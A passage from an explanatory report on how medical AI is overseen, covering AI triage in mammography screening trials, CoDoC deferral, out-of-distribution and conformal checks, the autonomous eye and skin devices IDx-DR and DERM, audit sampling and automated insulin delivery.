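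The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" that displayed a warning and the suspicious region if a radiologist called a highly suspicious scan normal. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. All scans still had two human readers.

Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the viewer with AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used that viewer. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images. The control group therefore received a larger share of difficult scans, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

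They estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given its readers and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then gave the most weight to scans that could have gone either way. The adjustment had a large effect:

| Rate per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
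| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

AI appeared to raise recalls by 16% before the adjustment and to lower them slightly afterwards. The adjustment is reasonable, and a range of checks gave similar results. But the adjustment can correct only for influences the researchers measured. If radiologists also switched viewers because an image looked odd in a way that the AI's tag didn't capture, some bias would remain. Randomisation protects MASAI from this problem. PRAIM also had no results on interval cancers yet, and some of its researchers work for Vara. Its main advantage is that it covered five makes of mammography machine, while MASAI covered only one.

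In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

### Dense breasts, younger women and implants

Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. About a third of the women in PRAIM had dense breasts. Because dense tissue is common, these women are atypical only if the calibration data under-represent them.

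| Group | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Dense breasts | Gain in sensitivity consistent across density | 7.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI, 6.2 without (+18.7%, interval −0.5% to +41.4%) |
| Aged 40–49 | More cancers found with AI | Not included |
| Aged 50–59 | More cancers found with AI | 5.7 per 1,000 with AI, 5.1 without (+12.1%, interval −3.6% to +30.5%) |
| Breast implants | Included, but no separate result | No separate result |

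These results are encouraging for density and age, though the PRAIM intervals for both groups just include no benefit. The evidence for women with implants is missing. They took part in MASAI, where radiographers took extra views with the implant pushed aside and the software analysed those too. But Hernström and colleagues don't report how many of these women there were or how they fared, and Gommers and colleagues broke sensitivity down only by age, density and type of cancer.

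Evidence is also scarce or absent for other small groups. Among the 2,173 women in MASAI with a history of breast cancer, screening detected ten cancers with AI and eight without, too few for a useful comparison. The trial didn't record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the population it invited had an immigrant background.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

Some researchers propose removing both readers from low-scoring scans, which would make the software an autonomous device for those women. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect by recalculating their results as if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's.

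If radiologists had not read the 154,891 scans that the software tagged normal, screening would have missed 20 cancers in the AI group. Finding them took 1,905 recalls, or about 95 per cancer, which a programme might reasonably consider too many.

But careful readers might have found more than 20 cancers. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning. In the control group, readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had also classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The tag may have made readers less watchful, although the numbers are small and radiologists' choice of viewer could have produced the same difference.

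A prospective trial has since tested the idea on 31,301 women. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied both standard double reading and the AI strategy to each woman's scans, as described in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening*. Under the AI strategy, radiologists would read only about a third of scans, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The strategy found 15% more cancers but also raised recalls by nearly 15%. Elías-Cabot and her colleagues report that both increases came from ordinary mammography, while detection and recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers.

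Running both strategies on the same women is safer, because standard readers can catch cancers in scans the software would have excluded. A programme that adopted the software strategy would lose this check and would discover its mistakes only when the cancers appeared later.

Radiologists also use information that the image doesn't contain. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that left low-scoring scans unread would need another way to act on those reports.

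### Deferral as an algorithm

A routing rule can do better than a fixed cut-off if it accounts for how well radiologists perform on the same scans. It should accept the AI's answer in the range of scores where the AI has proved more reliable than radiologists, and refer the rest to a clinician. CoDoC, a system from Google's researchers, learns this range from past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, published in Nature Medicine in 2023.

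CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It never sees the image. For scans that the AI would call normal, the rule is to refer those with score *z* if

λ*C*(*z*) > (1 − λ)*F*(*z*).

Here *C*(*z*) is the share of all cancers that have this score and the clinician would catch. *F*(*z*) is the share of all healthy women who have this score and whom the clinician would wrongly recall. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the programme values sensitivity over specificity. For scans the AI would recall, the comparison is between the false alarms the clinician would remove and the cancers she would wrongly dismiss.

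Suppose a programme will accept up to 50 false recalls to find one more cancer. Among 10,000 scans with fairly low scores, radiologists would catch 10 cancers and wrongly recall 300 women, or 30 per cancer, so CoDoC refers these scans to radiologists. Another 10,000 scans with very low scores include two cancers. Radiologists would catch one of them and wrongly recall 100 women, which is over the limit, so CoDoC accepts the AI's "normal" result for all of these scans.

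Cancers are so rare in screening that a handful of cases can change the estimates a lot, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. On large datasets this performed almost the same as searching for the best cut-offs, but it worked better on a small one.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the system on past scans from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. With uncertain scans going to standard double reading, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity stayed about the same (68.3%, compared with 67.6%). Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports 25% fewer false positives, though the rounded specificities imply about 20%.

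Deferring to a clinician doesn't always help. The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and it reduced false alarms for three of them. For the two best programs, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped much, even one that learned from the test answers. Deferral helps only if the clinician is right in cases where the AI is wrong and the score indicates which cases those are.

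Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work purely theoretical because it used historical opinions from clinicians who didn't know that a computer had selected their cases. In practice, a radiologist who received only difficult scans might read them differently. PRAIM used a similar approach in real clinics, where the algorithm gave confident answers at both ends of the scale and none in the middle, but radiologists still read every scan.

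### When a low score is wrong

CoDoC treats all scans with the same score alike. Suppose that, in the very-low-score example, the two cancers are both among 20 women with an unusual anatomy that the AI misreads. If radiologists read all 20 scans, they would catch one cancer and make at most 18 false recalls, well within the programme's limit of 50. But these scans score as low as the other 9,980, so CoDoC refers none of them to a radiologist.

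Deferral can partly protect a larger group. In the British data, the AI had much worse specificity than radiologists for women over 70. CoDoC referred more of these women without knowing their ages, because more of their scores fell in the range it had learned to refer. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC still didn't do better than the radiologist.

The AI performed worse at an American screening centre whose patients were not in its training data. But after the researchers retuned the deferral rule on local cases, the combined system was 6.9 percentage points more sensitive than a single radiologist and needed only about half as many human readings. Retuning requires local cases with known outcomes, which a programme can collect for a hospital but not for a very rare condition.

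Real scores suggest that the cancers radiologists find difficult are often difficult for software too. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Transpara gave its top score to 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers, but to only 45% of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares that version with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers given that score didn't improve (45.0% and 44.5%). Many interval cancers are invisible on the earlier scan, so no reader could have caught them. When the cancer was visible, a routing rule like MASAI's would often remove the second reader from a scan on which two readers had already missed it.

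Lobular cancer may be an example. It can look subtle on a mammogram, and it was the only main type of invasive cancer that screening with AI detected less often in MASAI (31 cases, compared with 40 under double reading). An earlier Spanish study found a similar pattern. Chance could explain the difference in MASAI, and a retrospective study cited by Hernström and colleagues didn't find especially low scores for lobular cancers.

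The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* used AI to add human reading instead. Two or three radiologists first reached a decision without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, senior readers reviewed her scan. This arrangement saves no work, but a false low score does no harm because the woman has already had her standard readings.

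### Detecting unfamiliar scans

Another safeguard, called out-of-distribution detection, is to check whether a scan resembles the training data before trusting its score. The simplest version relies on the AI's confidence, but that confidence can be very high for an image unlike any in the training data, because the AI was trained only to separate the examples it was given.

A better check measures how far the scan lies from the training examples. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers, or features, and the software compares the new list with the usual pattern. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training scans, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. For a scan with values *x* and *y*, the squared distance is

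*D*² = (*x*² − 1.8*xy* + *y*²) ÷ 0.19.

A scan with values of 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of about 1.5, which is unremarkable. A scan with values of 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of about 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own. The method can therefore detect a rare combination of ordinary features that would be missed by checking each feature separately. Other methods train several networks and look for scans on which they disagree, or train a network to reconstruct normal scans and flag those it reconstructs badly.

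Acting on such a check would require little extra reading. If MASAI had sent the most unusual 1% of scans to a second reader, this would have added at most about 530 readings to the 61,248 that radiologists did. A manufacturer could also exclude some patients on the label, but this works only for characteristics that staff know about beforehand.

The distance check detects unfamiliar images, whether or not the AI reads them correctly. A new mammography machine could make every scan look unfamiliar even though the AI still reads them well. A small, faint tumour hardly changes an otherwise ordinary mammogram, so the check doesn't flag the scan and its low score stands. The check is therefore more promising for unusual bodies than for unusual cancers.

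MASAI had a basic safeguard of this kind. When the software failed to analyse a scan, which happened 342 times, the scan went to standard double reading. This doesn't protect a woman whose scan the software analyses wrongly.

### A guaranteed error rate, on average

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed error rate to a model's set of possible answers. The developer takes *n* past cases with known outcomes that the model didn't train on. Each case gets a "strangeness" value, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The developer then chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

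With 999 cases and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 900th value. Suppose it is 0.6. For a new patient, the software keeps every answer with a strangeness of 0.6 or less, which means a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives cancer a 5% chance, the set contains only "normal", and the software can proceed. If it gives cancer a 45% chance, the set contains both answers, and the case goes to a clinician.

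The guarantee holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. Her true answer therefore falls beyond the cut-off at most 10% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces more sets that contain both answers.

In screening, this promise can be almost worthless because cancer is rare. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years. Software that answered "normal" for everyone would therefore meet a 1% error limit while missing every cancer. Developers can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off from past cancers alone, which guarantees that "cancer" stays in the set for a minimum share of cancers.

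The same problem arises for rare groups. Suppose 2% of patients are atypical, and the set contains the right answer for 91% of typical patients but only 41% of atypical ones. The overall figure is still the promised 90% (0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 41%), although the set misses the right answer for most atypical patients. An overall error rate of α limits the error rate in a group only to α divided by the group's share of patients. If a group makes up 1% of patients, the software could be wrong about every one of them and still have an overall error rate of 1%.

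A developer could calibrate separately for each group, but small groups provide too few cases. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 past cases, so a guarantee for cancers in women with implants requires at least 99 past cancers in such women. If 8 in 1,000 of these women have cancer, the developer needs records from more than 12,000 of them. With fewer cases, the method has to put both answers in every set, which would send all of these women to a radiologist.

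The guarantee also doesn't hold when new patients differ from the calibration cases, and recent screening data show that settings don't always carry over. Transpara's manufacturer calibrated it to give the top score to about a tenth of scans, but in MASAI only 7.2% received it, so about 1,500 fewer women than expected had a second reader. In PRAIM, the software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, while its developers had expected 60%. These figures show how the software sorted scans, not how often it was wrong. A programme could monitor them from its first week, whereas error rates take years to measure because interval cancers take years to emerge.

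None of MASAI, PRAIM or CoDoC used conformal prediction to route scans. A programme could still apply the same logic to women with implants, whom radiographers identify before the software scores the scan, by giving all of them two readers until there are enough results to justify fewer. A distance check is more likely to trigger a second reading for a woman whose unusual anatomy hasn't been recorded, because it doesn't depend on the score being uncertain.

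## Eye and skin checks without a clinician's review: limits on who may be tested

Autonomous devices depend even more than breast screening on identifying unusual patients in advance. No clinician checks each patient's result, so staff have to exclude unsuitable patients before testing.

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The disease is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The device is now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, 2023), and the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, 2026).

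### A visit, step by step

The clinic must first confirm that the patient is eligible. The FDA authorised the device for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy.

A member of staff then photographs each retina twice, from slightly different angles. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to authorisation. The operators in that trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

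Within seconds, the software checks whether the photographs are sharp, are well exposed and show the right area. If they don't pass, the operator has up to three attempts. If those fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has up to three more. About a quarter of trial participants needed the drops.

Once the photographs pass the quality check, a second algorithm looks for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy, a category that includes macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. A patient with a positive result needs to see an eye specialist, and a patient with a negative one comes back in a year. If the photographs never pass, the device gives no result. This is a form of deferral based on image quality rather than the confidence score used to route mammograms.

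### The 2018 trial

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. After the device's photographs were taken, specialist photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned its thickness. Expert readers graded these images without seeing the device's results. The trial therefore judged the device against much better evidence than the device had.

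The device produced a result for 819 of the 852 people whom the experts could grade (96.1%). It detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The trial's official estimates, from a statistical model, were 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

The 25 people with missed disease would have waited another year for a check. The device missed only one of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, so most of the 25 had less advanced disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside company held the software and results until the trial ended.

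The accuracy figures leave out 73 people because either the experts or the device had no usable photographs or grading for them. Nearly half of the 73 had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with a tenth of those in the analysis. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but the published counts show that a gap this large between Black participants and everyone else would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand trials. The trial found no effect of race on accuracy, but this applies only to people whose eyes both the experts and the device could assess.

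### Whom the device may not test

The trial excluded more people than the FDA's wording does, so the authorised use can include patients unlike anyone who took part.

| Patient | Outside the authorised use | Left out of the trial | How staff can tell beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 22, or without diagnosed diabetes | Yes | Yes | Medical record |
| Previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | Yes | Yes | Record, or asking |
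| Radiation damage to the retina, or a blocked retinal vein | Not in the wording above | Yes | Record, or asking |
| Past laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery | Not in the wording above | Yes | Record, or asking |
| Lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters | Not in the wording above | Yes | Asking |
| Unusual sensitivity to light, including from medicines | Not in the wording above | Yes | Record, or asking |

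This device's main protection for atypical patients is to exclude them from testing, because nobody who receives the result is in a position to question it. A family doctor usually can't grade a retina, and the device exists so that she doesn't have to. But she or a nurse can easily ask whether a patient has ever had laser treatment, which requires no expertise in reading images. Automation bias can't affect the answer because the device hasn't produced a result yet.

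An excluded patient goes to an eye specialist, as they would have without the device. Many of these patients already have a specialist because of their earlier diagnosis or treatment, so they lose little by being excluded. Later manufacturers have set similar limits. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a newer device only on people without a previous diagnosis, more than 1,200 in all.

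### Where exclusion fails

Exclusion protects a patient only if someone asks the questions on the checklist. Suppose a man with new floaters has his eyes photographed at a routine diabetes appointment because a busy nurse skips the checklist. Floaters can come from a torn retina, and the tear may lie outside the area in the photographs. The device reports that it hasn't detected retinopathy, which may be true, but the man concludes that his eyes are healthy and stops worrying about the floaters. The image quality check can't prevent this, because nothing is wrong with the photographs.

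Such patients are common in specialist settings. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tried the device on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021, and excluded nobody who agreed to take part. The youngest patient was 8 years old, and at least 101 had already received laser treatment on a retina.

An eligible patient can also have an eye disease that the device doesn't look for. In the 2018 trial, expert readers noticed a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 people and signs associated with macular degeneration in 26. The device reported "not detected" for 6 of the 11 and 13 of the 26. It flagged the others for retinopathy, so they would have reached a specialist, though for a different disease. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma.

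The device disadvantages only patients who would otherwise have had a full examination, in which a specialist might have noticed something else. More than half of American patients don't attend examinations as often as recommended, so the device probably does more good than harm overall. Clinics can reduce the harm by telling patients that the test covers only one disease.

Finally, some eligible patients never get a usable image. In the American trial this happened to 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. It was far more common in the German hospital, where only 63.4% of patients received a result. Staff there couldn't obtain photographs of 10.5% of patients, and the device couldn't analyse the photographs of another 26.1%. They didn't use eye drops or retake photographs that the software rejected, so the American procedure would have given more patients a result.

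The patients who most needed a check were among the least likely to get one from the device. Patients without a result were over 60 on average, compared with 46 for those with one. The device could analyse only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm, and it rejected the photographs of about 60% of patients with a documented cataract blocking the view. Of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no photographs.

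Hunfeld and colleagues had ophthalmologists examine every patient two days later, so no one in the study went without an examination. In ordinary practice, the patient has to make and keep another appointment. If only half of those who needed one did so, 160 of the 875 patients (18%) would have attended a screening visit but had no check at all.

Some of these failures come from the operator. A medical student in the German study took unusable photographs for 47% of patients on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months during the pandemic, the share rose to 19%. A small clinic that tests a few patients a month may never develop the skill.

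A device that rejects few photographs isn't necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different program at an Indian health centre, where human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade. The program accepted 46 of the 50, including all 21 with cataracts. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), another program rejected 20.9% of 4,537 patients as impossible to grade, compared with 13.1% for human graders. Rejecting more patients sends more people to specialists unnecessarily, but accepting unreadable photographs may give a normal result to a patient whose retina is obscured.

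### DERM: discharge without a dermatologist

The British company Skin Analytics makes DERM, which assesses suspicious moles and other skin lesions. After a general practitioner urgently refers a patient for possible skin cancer, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then classifies the lesion, choosing the most serious type if it has features of several. If the result is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review and is advised to return if the lesion changes. If DERM flags possible cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the photographs and decides what to do.

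In October 2023, DERM was still a class IIa device under the UK's own marking scheme, according to *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2023) by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to use. DERM now has a European CE mark that covers autonomous use, in class III, the highest-risk class. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that the certification also covered a version for ordinary smartphones without the lens.

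*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in the region will start using DERM from autumn 2026, joining 25 trusts in England that already do. Skin Analytics says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients, finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out.

The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. A device that discharged people at random would be right about 94% of the time. The 98% figure is more informative, though it comes from the company's own monitoring.

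NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. The draft had recommended only further research. In one study, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. In another, it caught 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient. Neither study was designed to show that DERM and dermatologists were equivalent, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. NICE updated parts of the guidance in March 2026 but did not change its recommendations.

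DERM is also limited to adults, and staff don't use it for lesions under hair, on nails, on mucous membranes such as the lips, or on the palms and soles. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for reasons like these. The person taking the photograph can see where the lesion is, so exclusions based on location should work well.

Limits on who may be tested can't exclude patients with a rare cancer, because nobody knows yet that they have one. DERM's categories include three types of invasive skin cancer, but not Merkel cell carcinoma, for example. DERM may still flag such a tumour because it resembles a cancer that its categories cover. If DERM doesn't flag it, the patient goes home, and neither the eligibility rules nor the photographer could have prevented that.

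### What a second reader adds

Hospitals can have a clinician check DERM's discharges, which NICE calls a second read. NICE cites an estimate that this would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 10,000 urgent referrals, about 600 people have cancer. DERM alone would wrongly discharge 30 of them, and the clinician would catch 18 (60%) of those, leaving 12 missed.

But at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed, and nearly all of those must have been correct. In the earlier formula, *c* is about 60% and *w* is 40% to 50%, so these readers were only slightly better than chance at picking out DERM's mistakes. The two figures come from different evaluations, so the comparison is rough. Some patients whose discharges were overturned may also have had a harmless condition that needed treatment. Still, one would expect this result from reviewers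 who see the same photograph as the device and know that a missed cancer is worse than a wasted appointment.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a trust with 10,000 referrals would save the equivalent of about 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. On the figures above, the second read therefore uses 50 appointments for each additional cancer it finds. Many patients would think this worthwhile, but it leaves fewer appointments for other patients. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that 120,000 people in 2023/24 waited longer than the 28-day standard to learn whether they had skin cancer. It advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how their staff use DERM.

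### Darker skin

For patients with black or brown skin, both bodies recommend a second read throughout the three years. NICE found that most of the evidence on DERM came from white patients. In one of the main studies no participant had black skin, and in another only 1% did. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with skin types 5 and 6, the darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, but NICE considered this too little data to rely on. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025, updated March 2026) still describes the evidence for these patients as limited and requires more before NICE will recommend routine use.

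Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send these patients to a clinician when DERM would have discharged them. They make up 2% to 4% of patients, so the extra work is small. The company also points out that NICE's recommendation is guidance, which hospitals can consider locally.

Like giving two readers to all women with implants, the rule works even when the software's result has high confidence. One weakness is that people with type 4 skin fall between NICE's groups, since it counts types 1 to 3 as white skin and requires more evidence on types 5 and 6. The second reader may also be least reliable for patients with darker skin, as Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians assess their lesions less accurately. A biopsy would give independent evidence, but most people with benign lesions would rather not have one.

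### What a run of successes can prove

No missed cancers in a small group is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a device has assessed 20 patients of a rare type and made no errors. If its true error rate for such patients is *p*, the probability of 20 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual practice is to treat an error rate as plausible until it would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is therefore the value of *p* for which

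(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The device could be wrong for about one such patient in seven and still have a perfect record. In the 2018 eye trial, the device detected all 16 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but by the same arithmetic it could still miss as many as 17% of such cases.

If no errors occur in *n* patients, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, unless *n* is very small. A tighter limit requires many more patients, and a single error raises the number needed by more than half.

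| To show that the error rate is at most | Patients needed with no errors | Patients needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Only patients with cancer can be used to measure how many cancers a device misses. To show that DERM misses no more than 5% of cancers in darker-skinned patients, the company would need to test it on at least 59 such cancers without a miss. NICE reports that fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. If DERM's patients are similar, finding 59 cancers in these groups would take about 11,800 cancers overall and nearly 200,000 urgent referrals. That is most of the patients DERM has ever assessed, and the number needed would be higher still because not everyone in these ethnic groups has skin of type 5 or 6.

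The calculation also assumes that the device stays the same. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases from two NHS hospitals. The company modified the algorithm partway through, as Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note in a commentary. For common cancers, evidence on a new version can accumulate quickly. For rare groups, an update could make years of evidence obsolete unless the company can show that the change doesn't affect those groups.

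### What a sampled audit would catch

A hospital that doesn't review every discharge can still check some of them. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes this arrangement for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The software is made by Oxipit, a client of the consultancy. A person regularly audits a sample of the software's outputs, as human-on-the-loop oversight after the event. Such auditing suits skin checks fairly well, since a hospital can call back a patient it wrongly discharged last week.

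DERM has several such forms of oversight. NICE asks for regular monitoring of DERM's performance, NHS England has set up an independent data oversight group, and the body that certified the device reviews the company's safety reports. NICE doesn't specify in its recommendations how many discharged patients a hospital should recheck.

Suppose a device discharges 30,000 people, of whom 150 (0.5%) have cancer, and an auditor re-examines one discharge in a hundred. Her 300 cases will include an average of 1.5 missed cancers. Even if she recognises every cancer she sees, the audit would not help about 148 of the 150 patients. There is a 22% chance that her sample contains none of the missed cancers.

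The audit is better at detecting a general decline. If a software fault tripled the error rate, the sample would contain four or five missed cancers on average. A hospital that investigated whenever it found four or more would notice the fault about two thirds of the time. If nothing had changed, it would still investigate about 7% of the time.

A random sample is nearly useless for checking atypical patients. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 people belong to a rare group, and 30 of these 600 have missed cancers. That 5% error rate is hardly better than the rate from discharging typical referrals at random. The auditor would see about six people from the group, with only a 26% chance of seeing any of the 30. If she did see one, she couldn't tell whether the error was isolated or part of a pattern.

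Checking all 600 would cover all 30, with twice as many reviews as the random sample. The second read for darker skin in effect does this. But the hospital has to know who belongs to the group, so a random sample is still the only audit that covers patients nobody has recognised as atypical.

The auditor also needs better evidence than the device had. If she sees only the photograph and catches 60% of the wrong discharges, like the second readers above, checking all 600 would find 18 of the 30. She may catch fewer if she gets used to agreeing with the device. NICE suggests that the company track how often clinicians and DERM disagree, to detect automation bias. A falling rate of disagreement could be a sign of that bias, but it could also mean that the device had improved.

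Cancer registries offer evidence that doesn't depend on the photograph. NICE names England's national registry as a possible source of data, and a hospital could use it to look for discharged patients who were later diagnosed with skin cancer. This check would cover all 30,000 people instead of 300, but it would take months or years, too late to spare those patients a delayed diagnosis. Analysts could not use it to find a group that DERM misjudges unless hospitals had recorded skin type and the site of the lesion when they took the photograph.

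## Automated insulin delivery: too many decisions to review one by one

A skin or eye check gives each patient one result, so a hospital could have a clinician recheck every result if it accepted the cost. An automated insulin delivery system typically calculates a new dose every five minutes, day and night. Clinicians can't check each dose as it's delivered. They can review the settings that affect the doses, but between appointments the wearer has to watch for problems.

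People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion and unconsciousness. Too little can make the blood dangerously acidic within hours, a condition called ketoacidosis, so withholding a dose is not a safe default.

*Automated closed-loop insulin delivery*, a summary of a British trial, describes a system in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm on a smartphone calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Most such systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still announces meals and the algorithm handles the rest. Control-IQ+, made by the American company Tandem, adjusts background (basal) insulin and can add a correction dose when it predicts high glucose, according to HCPLive (2026).

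These systems work well for typical users. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a 2021 review, describes a six-month trial of an earlier version, Control-IQ, in 168 people aged 14 or over. Among those using the system, time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group stayed at 59%.

### One five-minute cycle

Many systems use a predictive controller, an algorithm that forecasts glucose and chooses a dose to bring the forecast closer to a target. The example below uses invented numbers and a much simpler model than those in commercial controllers.

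Suppose a man uses about 40 units of insulin a day. His background rate is 0.84 units an hour, or 0.07 units per cycle, and one unit lowers his glucose by 45 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

1. **Forecast.** The sensor reads 190 mg/dL. The controller estimates that food he is still digesting will add 30, and that 1.2 units of earlier insulin still have to act, which will subtract 54. The forecast is 190 + 30 − 54 = 166 mg/dL.
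2. **Compare.** His target is 110 mg/dL, so the forecast is 56 too high.
3. **Choose a dose.** Removing 56 mg/dL takes 56 ÷ 45 = 1.24 extra units. The forecast may be wrong, so the controller spreads these over the next 12 cycles, at 0.10 units each. With the background insulin, the dose is 0.17 units.
4. **Apply safety limits.** The limits cap each dose at three times the background amount (0.21 units) and stop delivery if the forecast falls below 70 mg/dL. Neither limit applies, so the pump delivers 0.17 units.

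Five minutes later, the controller discards the rest of its plan and makes a new one from a new reading. Some systems forecast much further ahead than the one in this example. The vendor mylife Diabetescare describes forecasts of up to four hours.

One wrong dose usually does little harm, because it is small and later cycles can compensate for it. A wrong setting is more serious because it affects every cycle until somebody changes it.

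### What approving each dose would cost

The controller runs 288 cycles a day, or about 26,000 between quarterly clinic visits. A clinician who took 30 seconds to approve each dose would spend 2.4 hours a day on one patient, spread over all 24 hours. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analysed nearly a billion data points from more than 9,000 people. At that rate, reviewing a year of doses for 9,000 people would take about 4,000 full-time clinicians.

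Even with enough staff, waiting for approval would remove the speed that makes the system useful. If a clinician took 20 minutes to respond, four newer readings would have arrived and the proposed dose would be out of date. If she didn't respond at all, the pump would keep delivering its programmed background rate, as an ordinary pump does. The wearer could approve doses faster, but only while awake, and some of the system's largest benefits come at night.

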